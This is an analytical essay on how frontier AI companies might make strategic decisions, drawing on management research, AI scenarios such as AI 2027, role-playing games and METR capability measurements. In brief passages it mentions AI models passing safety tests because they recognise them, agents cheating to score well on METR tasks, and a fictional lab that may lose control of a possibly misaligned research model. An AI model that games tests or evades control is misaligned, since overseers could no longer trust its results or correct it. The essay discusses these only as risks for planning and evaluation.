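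The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people favour flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose one of four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects to allocating money generally. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% over the day, while the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the desired answer.

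The researchers also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert gave about 13. If the correlation between one person's answers was 0.3, the 351 answers contained about as much information as 351 / (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 76 independent ones. Comparing each expert with their own earlier answers would recover some of the lost precision. The shift is probably real, but it is less certain than the published significance levels imply.

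This is the result that matters most for a company buying compute, because an exit clause is valuable only to executives who are willing to pay for flexibility. Even after the exercise, half of the answers favoured the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was so poor that it needed money whatever happened. Executives who believe that compute will always be scarce could reason the same way. They would also have their own money and reputations at stake, whereas the transport experts were not accountable for their advice.

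Leaders with firm views may be especially hard to persuade. In the second workshop, experts changed 71% of all their judgements after working with one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Part of the gap is an artefact, because someone already certain that an investment is good cannot become more favourable. Schoemaker and Phadnis have both since written practical advice on scenario planning, so they have a stake in the method, although Phadnis's results do little to promote it.

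Scenarios may be more useful for abandoning a strategy than for choosing one. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who imagined different futures were better at switching, apparently because they came to believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before. A lab that has prospered for years by training larger models might also find it hard to switch if that approach stopped working. But the game's designers knew that a change was necessary, whereas an executive with one disappointing model doesn't know whether the strategy has failed or the next training run will do better.

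### Speed

In 1984 and 1985, Kathleen Eisenhardt and L. J. Bourgeois studied fast decisions in the microcomputer industry, which made early desktop machines. IBM had entered the market, Texas Instruments was in decline, and the technology was changing so quickly that market information was often wrong or out of date. *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (Bourgeois and Eisenhardt, 1988) compared four firms and concluded that the successful ones made major decisions carefully but quickly, and that they chose bold strategies and then carried them out in small, safe steps.

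In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied how eight anonymized firms with 50 to 500 employees made strategic decisions. Her team interviewed every top manager and traced one or two major decisions at each firm, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six to 18 months.

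Eisenhardt found that fast decision-makers used more information and considered more options than slow ones, the reverse of what earlier researchers had generally assumed. Executives at the fast firms held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week and followed figures such as orders, cash and engineering progress daily or weekly. At Omicron, a slow firm, executives spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends, and the chief executive described his targets as subjective. Eisenhardt concludes that current information speeds up decisions while forecasts do not. Her evidence is less clear-cut, because executives at Zap, a fast firm, began looking for an alliance after their computer model predicted a cash shortage.

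The fast firms also compared slightly more options at once, an average of 3.2 per decision against exactly two at the slow firms, although two of the fast firms' options were to leave things as they were. Considering options at the same time probably mattered more than how many there were. While negotiating with several possible partners, Zap also explored bank loans, venture capital and selling shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Executives at Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, then needed another five to find a replacement when it collapsed.

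Like adaptive planners, the fast teams decided some of their responses in advance. Zap's managers chose milestones that would trigger the share offering. Triumph's executives prepared for the worst outcome of each major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out". A company buying compute could do the same by negotiating with two suppliers at once and agreeing beforehand what to do with the machines if demand is lower than expected.

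Sales were growing at all four fast firms during the study and at none of the slow ones. If speed and growth were unrelated, the chance of this match among eight firms would be one in 70. That figure overstates the evidence, because Eisenhardt formed her hypotheses after searching the cases for patterns. She herself calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". Growing firms may also decide faster because they have more money and less to argue about.

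The sample includes firms that later failed, so it is less biased than a collection of success stories. But a firm ruined by a hasty decision in 1983 could not be interviewed in 1984. Suppose half of all fast firms double their sales and the other half fail, while every slow firm's sales stay the same. The two groups' total sales would still be equal, but a researcher who saw only the survivors would find that every fast firm had doubled its sales.

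In 1984, Fredrickson and Mitchell had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about careful analysis. They studied an unstable industry and found that companies with more exhaustive decision processes performed worse. They argued that in such conditions threats and opportunities keep changing and can't be thoroughly understood. Part of the disagreement with Eisenhardt is about what counts as thorough. Her fast teams looked at several options but analysed each one quickly, while some of the slow teams spent months on one, and a measure of exhaustiveness alone would not capture that difference.

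*Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness* (Forbes, 2007) gives two further reasons why such studies contradict each other. Researchers usually theorise about decision quality but measure company performance, which also depends on regulation, industry structure and many other factors. They also use "instability" for two different conditions. In the first, which Forbes calls uncertainty, managers don't know what will happen but can estimate the odds, so gathering more information helps. In the second, ambiguity, they don't know the odds or what determines them, so more information may only give them more theories to choose from.

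Forbes proposes that thorough analysis improves decisions only where information is both plentiful and clear in meaning. Film studios, for example, have plenty of data on past films but can't agree on why some succeeded. His proposal fits a 2004 study by Atuahene-Gima and Li of high-technology ventures, which found that the effect of thorough analysis differed between unstable environments, but he does not test it.

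A frontier AI company faces both conditions at once. Its records of paid usage are plentiful and fairly clear, so careful analysis should help it set prices and estimate demand for the next few months. It has little information about rivals' unreleased models. Safety tests can produce a lot of data, but if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, repeating the test won't make the results any clearer. The company would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a small, closely monitored internal deployment. Forbes notes that some scholars of ambiguity recommend carefully targeted trials for much the same reason.

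Eisenhardt's findings apply best to AI decisions that a company can correct within weeks, such as product features, prices and staffing. She suggests that executives learn by deciding, so slow teams learn less. That argument is weak where the first mistake could be disastrous. Executives can also learn little from current sales figures about demand for machines that will arrive 18 months later. A company can take small, safe steps by releasing a model to a few customers first, but not by publishing the weights. Eisenhardt also measured success by the firm's own performance, which leaves out the harm that an unsafe AI model could do to outsiders.

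The benefit of speed also seems to depend on the industry. In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts* (1991), Judge and Miller found that faster decisions went with better performance only in a fast-changing industry. AI companies are in such an industry, but fast decisions can create pressure to make the next ones faster still, as Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning found at the start-up they studied in *The Speed Trap* (2002).

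Hurried decisions can use up the time they save. Suppose a team has to settle *n* questions, spends *t* days on each and later has to redo a share *p* of its decisions, including those it has already redone. The total time is

*n* × *t* / (1 − *p*).

A team that has ten questions to decide, spends a day on each attempt and has to redo 10% of its attempts needs about 11 days. If it halves the time per attempt but has to redo 50%, it needs 10 days, a saving of only about one day. If it has to redo more than 55%, the faster pace takes longer than the slower one. An AI company could check for this by counting how many of its decisions it reverses within a month or two. If that number rises whenever the company decides faster, its leaders are probably going too fast.

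### Powerful chief executives

Eisenhardt found that companies did not consistently decide faster when one person was in charge. Some autocrats were fast, but others were slow, apparently because a chief executive who works alone has too much to do and nobody to test ideas on. At Alpha, the chief executive worked by himself on one product for most of a year, and his entire team rejected it when he presented it. With the annual planning meeting less than a month away, he chose a different product without consulting anyone.

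Fast firms settled disagreements by what one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discussed the matter, and if they could not agree, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. Most managers were content to have a say without making the final decision. Presidential insisted on full consensus, which in effect gave every manager a veto, and took 18 months to choose a product. If the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, the delay from a veto still costs money, but it may be justified to prevent a mistake that the company could not undo.

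Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, examined the effects of a dominant chief executive at eight of the 12 microcomputer firms they contacted. Managers rated one another's influence over major decisions from 0 to 10, and the heads of the two most centralised firms, First and Alpha, each scored 9.6. Politics, by which the researchers meant covert tactics such as private lobbying and withholding information, was greatest in the four firms with the most centralised power, two of which later closed.

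Such tactics are particularly harmful in a company that has to react quickly, because they distort what its leaders know. The chairman of First kept considering a new name for the firm after his managers thought the idea had been dropped, and did not raise it again until three weeks before the final decision. At Alpha, the head of research believed that the head of sales favoured a computer compatible with IBM's, when the head of sales completely opposed it. The head of an AI company who punishes disagreement might hear that everyone supports a launch, while several senior researchers privately think the model is unsafe.

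The studies of speed and politics cover only ten firms between them, and six of those firms are in both, so the two studies are not fully independent.

| Firm | Months per decision | Politics among top managers | Sales trend, 1983–84 | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | Not studied | Up | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Forefront | 2 | Low | Up | Went public |
| Zap | 3 | Low | Up | Sales up 50%, went public |
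| Promise | 4 | Low | Up | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | Low after a change of chief executive | Flat | Sales up 50%, became profitable |
| Neutron | 12 | High | Flat | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | High | Down | Sales down 1%, small profit |
| Presidential | 18 | Not studied | Flat | Sales down 30%, more losses |
| First | Not studied | High | Flat | Little change |
| Cowboy | Not studied | High | Down | Closed |

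Among the six shared firms, the three fast ones had little politics and two of the three slow ones had a lot, so the data cannot separate the effect of speed from that of politics. Omicron, the third slow firm, might have helped, but the paper on speed attributes its recovery partly to its new chief executive making decisions faster, while the paper on politics attributes it partly to his sharing power. Both explanations may be true, but the same recovery cannot count as separate evidence for each.

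Poor performance may also lead to centralised power rather than result from it. Neutron was already weak when its owners brought in a new chief executive to "take charge". Eisenhardt and Bourgeois acknowledge this and think that performance and centralised power influence each other.

Larger datasets suggest that powerful chief executives make results more variable, but not necessarily worse. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more power over decisions. They counted being a founder as one source of that power. The link may not be entirely causal, because founders may be drawn to riskier businesses, or keep control mainly in young companies whose results vary a lot anyway.

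Simple statistics can explain why shared decisions would be less extreme. Suppose each of *n* executives estimates how much risk the company can safely take. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. If the company follows the average estimate, its typical error is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

One person deciding alone has a typical error of *σ*. If five executives average their estimates and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls to 0.77*σ*. If errors follow a bell curve and disaster occurs whenever the company overestimates the safe level by more than 2*σ*, the chance of disaster is 2.3% with one decision-maker and 0.5% with these five. If the correlation is 0.9, the chance with five is still about 1.9%. Five founders who have worked together for years and read the same reports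 may therefore provide much less protection than five independent decision-makers would.

Averaging also removes good extremes. If a chief executive sees an opportunity or a danger that colleagues have missed, sharing the decision weakens the response. A powerful leader can stop a launch that everyone else wants or push through one that they oppose. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's four centralised firms all had poor results, but this could happen even if results vary among such firms. If half of all such firms did badly, four picked at random would all do badly one time in 16.

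Investors can tolerate this variability by holding shares in many companies, so that one big success offsets several failures. The public can't spread its risk this way if a single AI accident causes enormous harm, because another lab's success would not make up for it. The case for letting someone block the riskiest decisions is therefore stronger than it looks from share returns alone, though the case is weaker for ordinary product decisions.

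None of these researchers measured quite the kind of power that matters most at AI companies. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois asked colleagues who influenced each decision, which can differ greatly from who holds the votes. Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta, for example, doesn't show whether he listens to his managers before he decides. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt found that the successful firms combined a powerful, decisive chief executive with an equally powerful management team. By that account, an AI company with a dominant founder could still decide well if senior staff learn of major decisions early and can object without damaging their careers. For a release that the company cannot reverse, it may matter more whether they could stop a founder who ignored them.

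## Written scenarios and role-playing exercises about AI development

Writers and game designers have imagined AI companies that must decide whether to keep using a product that might be working against them, a decision none of the managers in those studies faced. These stories and games can show which problems might arise together and what a company would need to prepare in advance. They are weaker evidence of what a real company would do, because the writers and players choose the company's actions.

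### One path or ten endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imagined company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project. He and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and wrote a new one the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

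The hardest decision in the story comes in 2027. OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, but doesn't know whether the model shares its makers' goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. According to AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, OpenBrain could lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but would give up its lead if it shut the model down. Pausing research for a two-week investigation would use up about a quarter of the lead, and pausing for three months would use up all of it.

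The size of the lead is an assumption, though. Early in the story, AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, and with a nine-month lead the company could finish the longer investigation and still be first. The "race" ending was also written first, and the "slowdown" ending was added to depict a more hopeful outcome. The two endings are therefore not evidence that a company is as likely to slow down as to race.

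*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates or several compete. To develop them, the Centre started from combinations of answers to yes-or-no questions, a method called morphological analysis.

One of them, the Plateau, contains a go/no-go decision much like those of a real lab. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the compute of any public model. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe both outcomes in *Advanced AI*. If the run disappoints, AI share prices collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep using cheap and helpful models. If it succeeds, rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods. Within four months another company, OmniAI, has a comparable model and releases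 it for anyone to download. Outsiders then remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model for a wave of automated hacking.

The public is worse off after the run that succeeds for the company. A board that asked only whether the run would work would miss what rivals might do with the result a few months later.

The centre's scenarios are less helpful for some of a company's other decisions. The original 25 variables included a leading company crossing one of its own safety thresholds before it had protections ready. The researchers left this out of the core list, partly because they could not tell whether the company would find a way to carry on. They also left out futures in which a company publishes the weights of a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows, because they thought these less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely. A company deciding whether to publish weights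 would therefore see only futures in which publishing them goes badly.

The centre consulted 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to the industry. This kept out commercial interests, but also people with current experience of how labs make decisions. The researchers first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but after feedback from reviewers they added an ending in which the rivalry continues without it.

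### Stories that test a plan

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a plan for "Magma", an imagined company that takes the dangers of AI seriously but has competitors that may not. Clymer advises Magma to scale up quickly until AI greatly speeds up its own research. Until then, it should spend most of its safety effort on preparation, such as making its security much stronger and getting ready to use AI for safety research. Of these works, this is the closest to a strategy document for a lab. The plan depends on Magma noticing when its research has sped up enough that it should change course.

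The AI Futures Project has since moved from predicting to recommending. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development. AI would otherwise have taken over all AI research in 2030, but the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at everything, until 2040. Companies make their AI research public, which lets dozens of others catch up. The project recommends the agreement but does not expect it to happen. The later events are intended as predictions of what would follow if it did.

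Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the new scenario a "wish list". Semafor's reviewer, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, found it a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. That is a fair objection to the scenario as a forecast, but it matters less if the purpose is to find out what an agreement would need to work.

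Scenario scrutiny tests whether a proposed policy could plausibly make things better. The writer tries to tell a detailed, plausible story in which it does, asking at each step what happens next, and checks whether any person or organisation in the story could do better by acting differently. If so, the story probably relies on wishful thinking. Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny concentrates on the weak points of a single plan.

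In the project's own draft, for example, the writers wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. When they wrote the scene, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also changed their recommendations, since work on verification now had to begin years before any agreement.

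A company could examine its own rules in the same way, by writing a story in which it follows one. Suppose the rule is "We will stop using a model internally if it fails a safety test." The story would have to include someone who can switch off thousands of agents at once, and staff who can investigate the failure without the agents' help. It would also have to show how the company deals with customers whose work stops. If nobody can write those scenes, the company isn't ready to follow its rule.

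Passing the test is only weak evidence for a plan, because a plan can work in one plausible story and fail in most others. The question about incentives is also less reliable when one person has great power. A reader of the project's essay objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and a founder whom nobody can overrule could do the same. The AI Futures Project suggests asking "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?", which is useful for any plan that relies on a chief executive's good judgement.

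The project has also applied its modelling to real decisions. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of two measures Amodei announced at Anthropic, a six-week pretraining delay and a trial of a 14-day wait. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

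The widely reported measure may therefore matter less than the little-noticed one. However, these are median estimates from the project's own model, and they assume that Anthropic makes a temporary experiment permanent.

### What the companies have published

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate case, disaster is possible, but a lot of research could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make such systems safe, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world. Anthropic used these cases to explain why it funds several kinds of safety research at once. This is the closest public example of a lab basing a choice on scenarios, but the published explanation may differ from the reasoning that led to the choice.

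Amodei still refers to something like the pessimistic case in his recent writing. Lifland quotes him as believing that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he doesn't name any observation there that would change his mind, so the statement isn't a trigger for stopping.

Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) sorts futures by how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how quickly it then improves. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. Altman wrote that many of his colleagues thought an early arrival followed by slow improvement was safest, partly because there would be fewer spare chips for a sudden jump. The argument supports OpenAI's strategy of building AGI early, but it weakens as AI companies order more chips.

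Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from assumptions instead of scenarios. One is that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, the researchers can hope to find and fix problems step by step. This could go wrong if a model passes both the trigger and the danger level at once, a risk described in the theory section.

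Anthropic's later scenarios are for governments. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic presents *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* as its views on competition between the US and China. On the same page, it argues for strict export controls on chips and a lasting lead for democracies. Its Economic Policy Framework matches government policies to different levels of disruption from AI. Both documents may reflect how Anthropic's leaders think, but neither is evidence of how they decided on a training run or a compute order.

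| Scenario | How the writers built it | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | One path, written period by period, with a second ending | Whether to keep using a model that may be unsafe |
| Five futures, by the Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions, then ten endings | Which government policies work in several futures |
| Plan for Magma, by Clymer | Stages in the growth of one imagined company | How a lab divides its effort between scaling and safety |
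| *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project | One path that follows from a recommended agreement | Whether the US and China should slow down together |
| Three cases from 2023, by Anthropic | Three levels of difficulty in making AI safe | Which safety research to fund |
| Economic framework, by Anthropic | Several levels of economic disruption | How governments should support workers |

To show that a lab used a scenario to make a choice, an outsider would need a record of the options, the scenario the executives considered and what they changed afterwards. A similar record exists for UPS and its retail locations. No frontier AI company appears to have published one.

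The evidence that scenarios reach politicians is better. US vice-president J. D. Vance has said he read *AI 2027*, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim of *AI 2040* was careful analysis, not persuasion. But tportal, relaying an interview with the Washington Post, reports that he hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate when an American president panics about AI. He may well have both aims. A company that adopts such a scenario for planning should check which futures its authors had a reason to emphasise.

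### Why a detailed story seems too likely

People tend to judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario in great detail can have this effect on the people who write it. Readers may be affected too, particularly when a skilled blogger, Scott Alexander, has rewritten the story to make it engaging.

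The conjunction fallacy is a particular problem in long scenarios. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reader who finds every step convincing could still be wrong to plan as though the ending were likely.

The dates in *AI 2027* caused a related misunderstanding. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that they had thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive later. A company that ordered chips to arrive by 2027 because of the title would have misread the forecast.

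However, a company rarely needs the whole scenario to be true. To prepare for OpenBrain's dilemma, executives need only believe they might one day doubt a valuable model while a rival is close behind. The danger is greater when a company studies only one scenario. The transport experts who worked through one assigned future mostly changed their minds in favour of investments that suited it. The AI Futures Project recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, but *AI 2027* is much better known than any alternative.

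*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review RAND published in April, proposes using forecasts as scenarios. The reviewers argue that leaders should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures rather than when AGI will arrive, just as military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They consider current forecasting methods immature because few forecasts have reached their target dates and AI systems often reach top scores on a new test within two years.

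Differing definitions add to the confusion. In a survey the review cites, the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Two planning teams could use the same survey and prepare for milestones 69 years apart.

The review also recommends that planners drop any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The first condition needs a success rate, because a model that finishes such a project once is very different from one that usually does. It could also be met soon. METR's measurement for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, or about two working days. If that doubles every four months, it would reach two working weeks in about nine months.

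Sarma and colleagues address much of their advice to the US government, but they also ask frontier AI companies to develop standard measures of how far AI is automating the companies' own research. They recognise that each company may hesitate to share its figures if the others don't. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review, which is awkward given that advice, although RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

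### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each, and most had eight to 12 players.

The players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions that it devises itself and divides its research effort between two lines of AI development. The limit on actions forces teams to prioritize. All teams commit before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides the results, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

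The facilitators identified 12 recurring patterns. Companies generally raced. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Spying was common, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so nobody won outright. Companies sided with their own country's government, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Conflicts over Taiwan sometimes disrupted chip supplies, which slowed progress without stopping it. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, and even then players often deceived one another.

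These conclusions come from the memories of three people who also helped to design the game. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each session, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. A fourth researcher, who had not run any games, gave each of the three the forms from their own sessions. They each listed the patterns they remembered, then grouped their answers as a team. Working separately at first reduced the risk of copying, but they had been exchanging experiences for years.

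The rules also made some of the patterns likely. The designers wanted to simulate something like a race, told the teams how to win and gave them resources to track, so players could be expected to compete for those resources. Facilitators also decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, and their methods varied. A company could therefore learn little about its real risk from the share of games that ended in disaster.

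The companies' neglect of safety is more informative because the players chose it. The players had only two policy actions per turn, and an action used on safety could not be used on anything else. Executives have more time and staff, but they also have to divide their attention.

Groups from AI companies played only four of the 43 games. Even if the same pattern had appeared in all four, it might be absent from half of such games in general. A pattern that occurs in 47% of such games would appear in all four about one time in 20.

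A team of two or three players also leaves out most of what happens inside a company, including the influence of a board, a safety committee and worried investors. The game therefore cannot test whether a committee or an independent trust would stop a chief executive who wanted to race.

### What people from the labs expect

Kokotajlo has described an informal vote he held at a talk to about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

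One month is far less than the scenario authors want. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. If he and the audience are both right, no company could reduce the risk that far by slowing down on its own, however sincere its leaders are.

The vote is weak evidence, though. Most of the audience did not work at a frontier lab, people could see how others were voting, and Kokotajlo tells the story to support his own argument. The voters were also predicting what a company would do, without having to make the decision themselves. A secret vote among the executives who would make that decision would be far more useful.

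### Companies run by language models

In *Frontier Autolab* (September 2026), the independent researcher Ghosh used AI in place of human players to simulate a small technology company at nine dates from 1990 to 2040. At each date, language models playing three departments read a briefing about the world at the time and made proposals. A "red team" attacked the proposals, and a simulated chief executive decided what the company would become. A judge, also a language model, scored the decision and added lessons to a playbook for the next date.

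Ghosh ran the sequence four times. Six of the nine dates were far enough in the past for the judge to compare the decisions with history, giving 24 comparisons. In all 24, the judge rated the company higher for recognising the coming change than for choosing where to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of ten. In the 1996 round of the first run, for example, a department suggested ranking search results by what people clicked on, but the company built a system for exchanging business documents and abandoned the search idea two years later.

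Ghosh attributes the gap to boards choosing businesses close to what the company already had, as human managers often do. Part of the gap may simply reflect the number of proposals. Three departments made two proposals each. If every proposal had an independent 30% chance of naming the right change, at least one of the six would do so 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), but a board that picked one at random would be right only 30% of the time. The right change would then be proposed more often than it was chosen, even if the board had no preference for its old business.

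In one run, the red team set a numerical condition for every project, such as stopping unless at least three of ten support managers confirmed a recurring problem. The company spent 50 simulated years on small manual trials and never built a product, yet it received the highest average score for the historical dates. Ghosh concludes that a strong critic can stop a company from making progress, which is a reasonable warning about badly chosen conditions. But this was also the only run whose playbook consisted entirely of lessons about procedure, so the red team may not have been the cause. The scoring rewarded caution and did not penalise missed opportunities. Missing some opportunities would be justified for a lab that might cause irreversible harm.

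The models' knowledge of history is a bigger problem. Scores generally rose from one historical date to the next, but the judge also found more signs of hindsight in the higher-scoring decisions, so the model playing the company may have been remembering who won rather than learning. The same model played both the company and the judge in every run. The later runs probably had access to records of the first run, and a human operator wrote one decision during a service outage.

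Ghosh treats the results as evidence about language models, not real companies. They could still matter to frontier AI companies, where agents increasingly prepare options for executives, who might want to know whether those agents favour projects close to the current business. Ghosh proposes better tests for this, including invented histories that a model cannot have memorised and a judge from a different family of models.

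### Players with nothing to lose

Human players lose no money, job or reputation if their company fails, so they may take risks that a real executive would avoid. They may also be more generous, because the profits they give up are imaginary. It is hard to know which effect is stronger. Many of the people who played Intelligence Rising already worked on AI or were training to, and those at its five conference sessions were especially concerned about the risks. Their companies generally raced anyway, which may mean that competition is hard to resist, or just that racing makes a better game.

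A more controlled exercise could answer narrower questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of game in which organisers change one condition and compare the players' decisions. For instance, organisers could add a committee with the power to block releases in half of the games. Neither group would face real consequences, so their absence would distort the comparison less than it distorts any single result.

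This would take many games. If the committee reduced the share that ended in a dangerous launch from 80% to 50%, the organisers would need about 78 games to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect at the usual 5% significance level. At the rate of Intelligence Rising, that would take about seven years, and the technology in the game would be badly out of date by then. Language models could play the same number of games much faster, but their choices might differ from those of executives who could lose their company.

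## Forecasts and internal measurements: how far ahead companies can see

Executives at real AI companies have better information than players in a game, because they can use outside tests of what models can do, forecasts built on those tests, and their own records of how much research their models carry out. In 2026 these sources all indicated fast progress, but their estimates of the pace varied widely.

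### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If *h* is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

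1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, and on the same curve the model would reach 90% only on tasks of about 18 minutes or less. The shorter horizons are more relevant to an executive who wants to hand over work without checking it.

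A company also cannot assume that a second attempt will fix a failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time. Models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole.

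### A trend that depends on where it starts

When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the length of tasks models can complete would grow about 7-fold, 18-fold or 71-fold over the 18 months between ordering compute and receiving it.

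Which trend to use depends on what caused the recent speed-up. If companies gained mainly by moving compute into reinforcement learning (RL), growth should slow once RL takes up a large share of their compute. If models are speeding up the research that improves them, growth could become faster still. The curve alone cannot distinguish between these causes. Fitting the trend only to newer models captures recent changes but leaves fewer data points, so one unusual release can shift the result.

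The newest measurements are the least precise. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. When a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so a few failures largely determine the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the two ends of the range are about 14 months of progress apart. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

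METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

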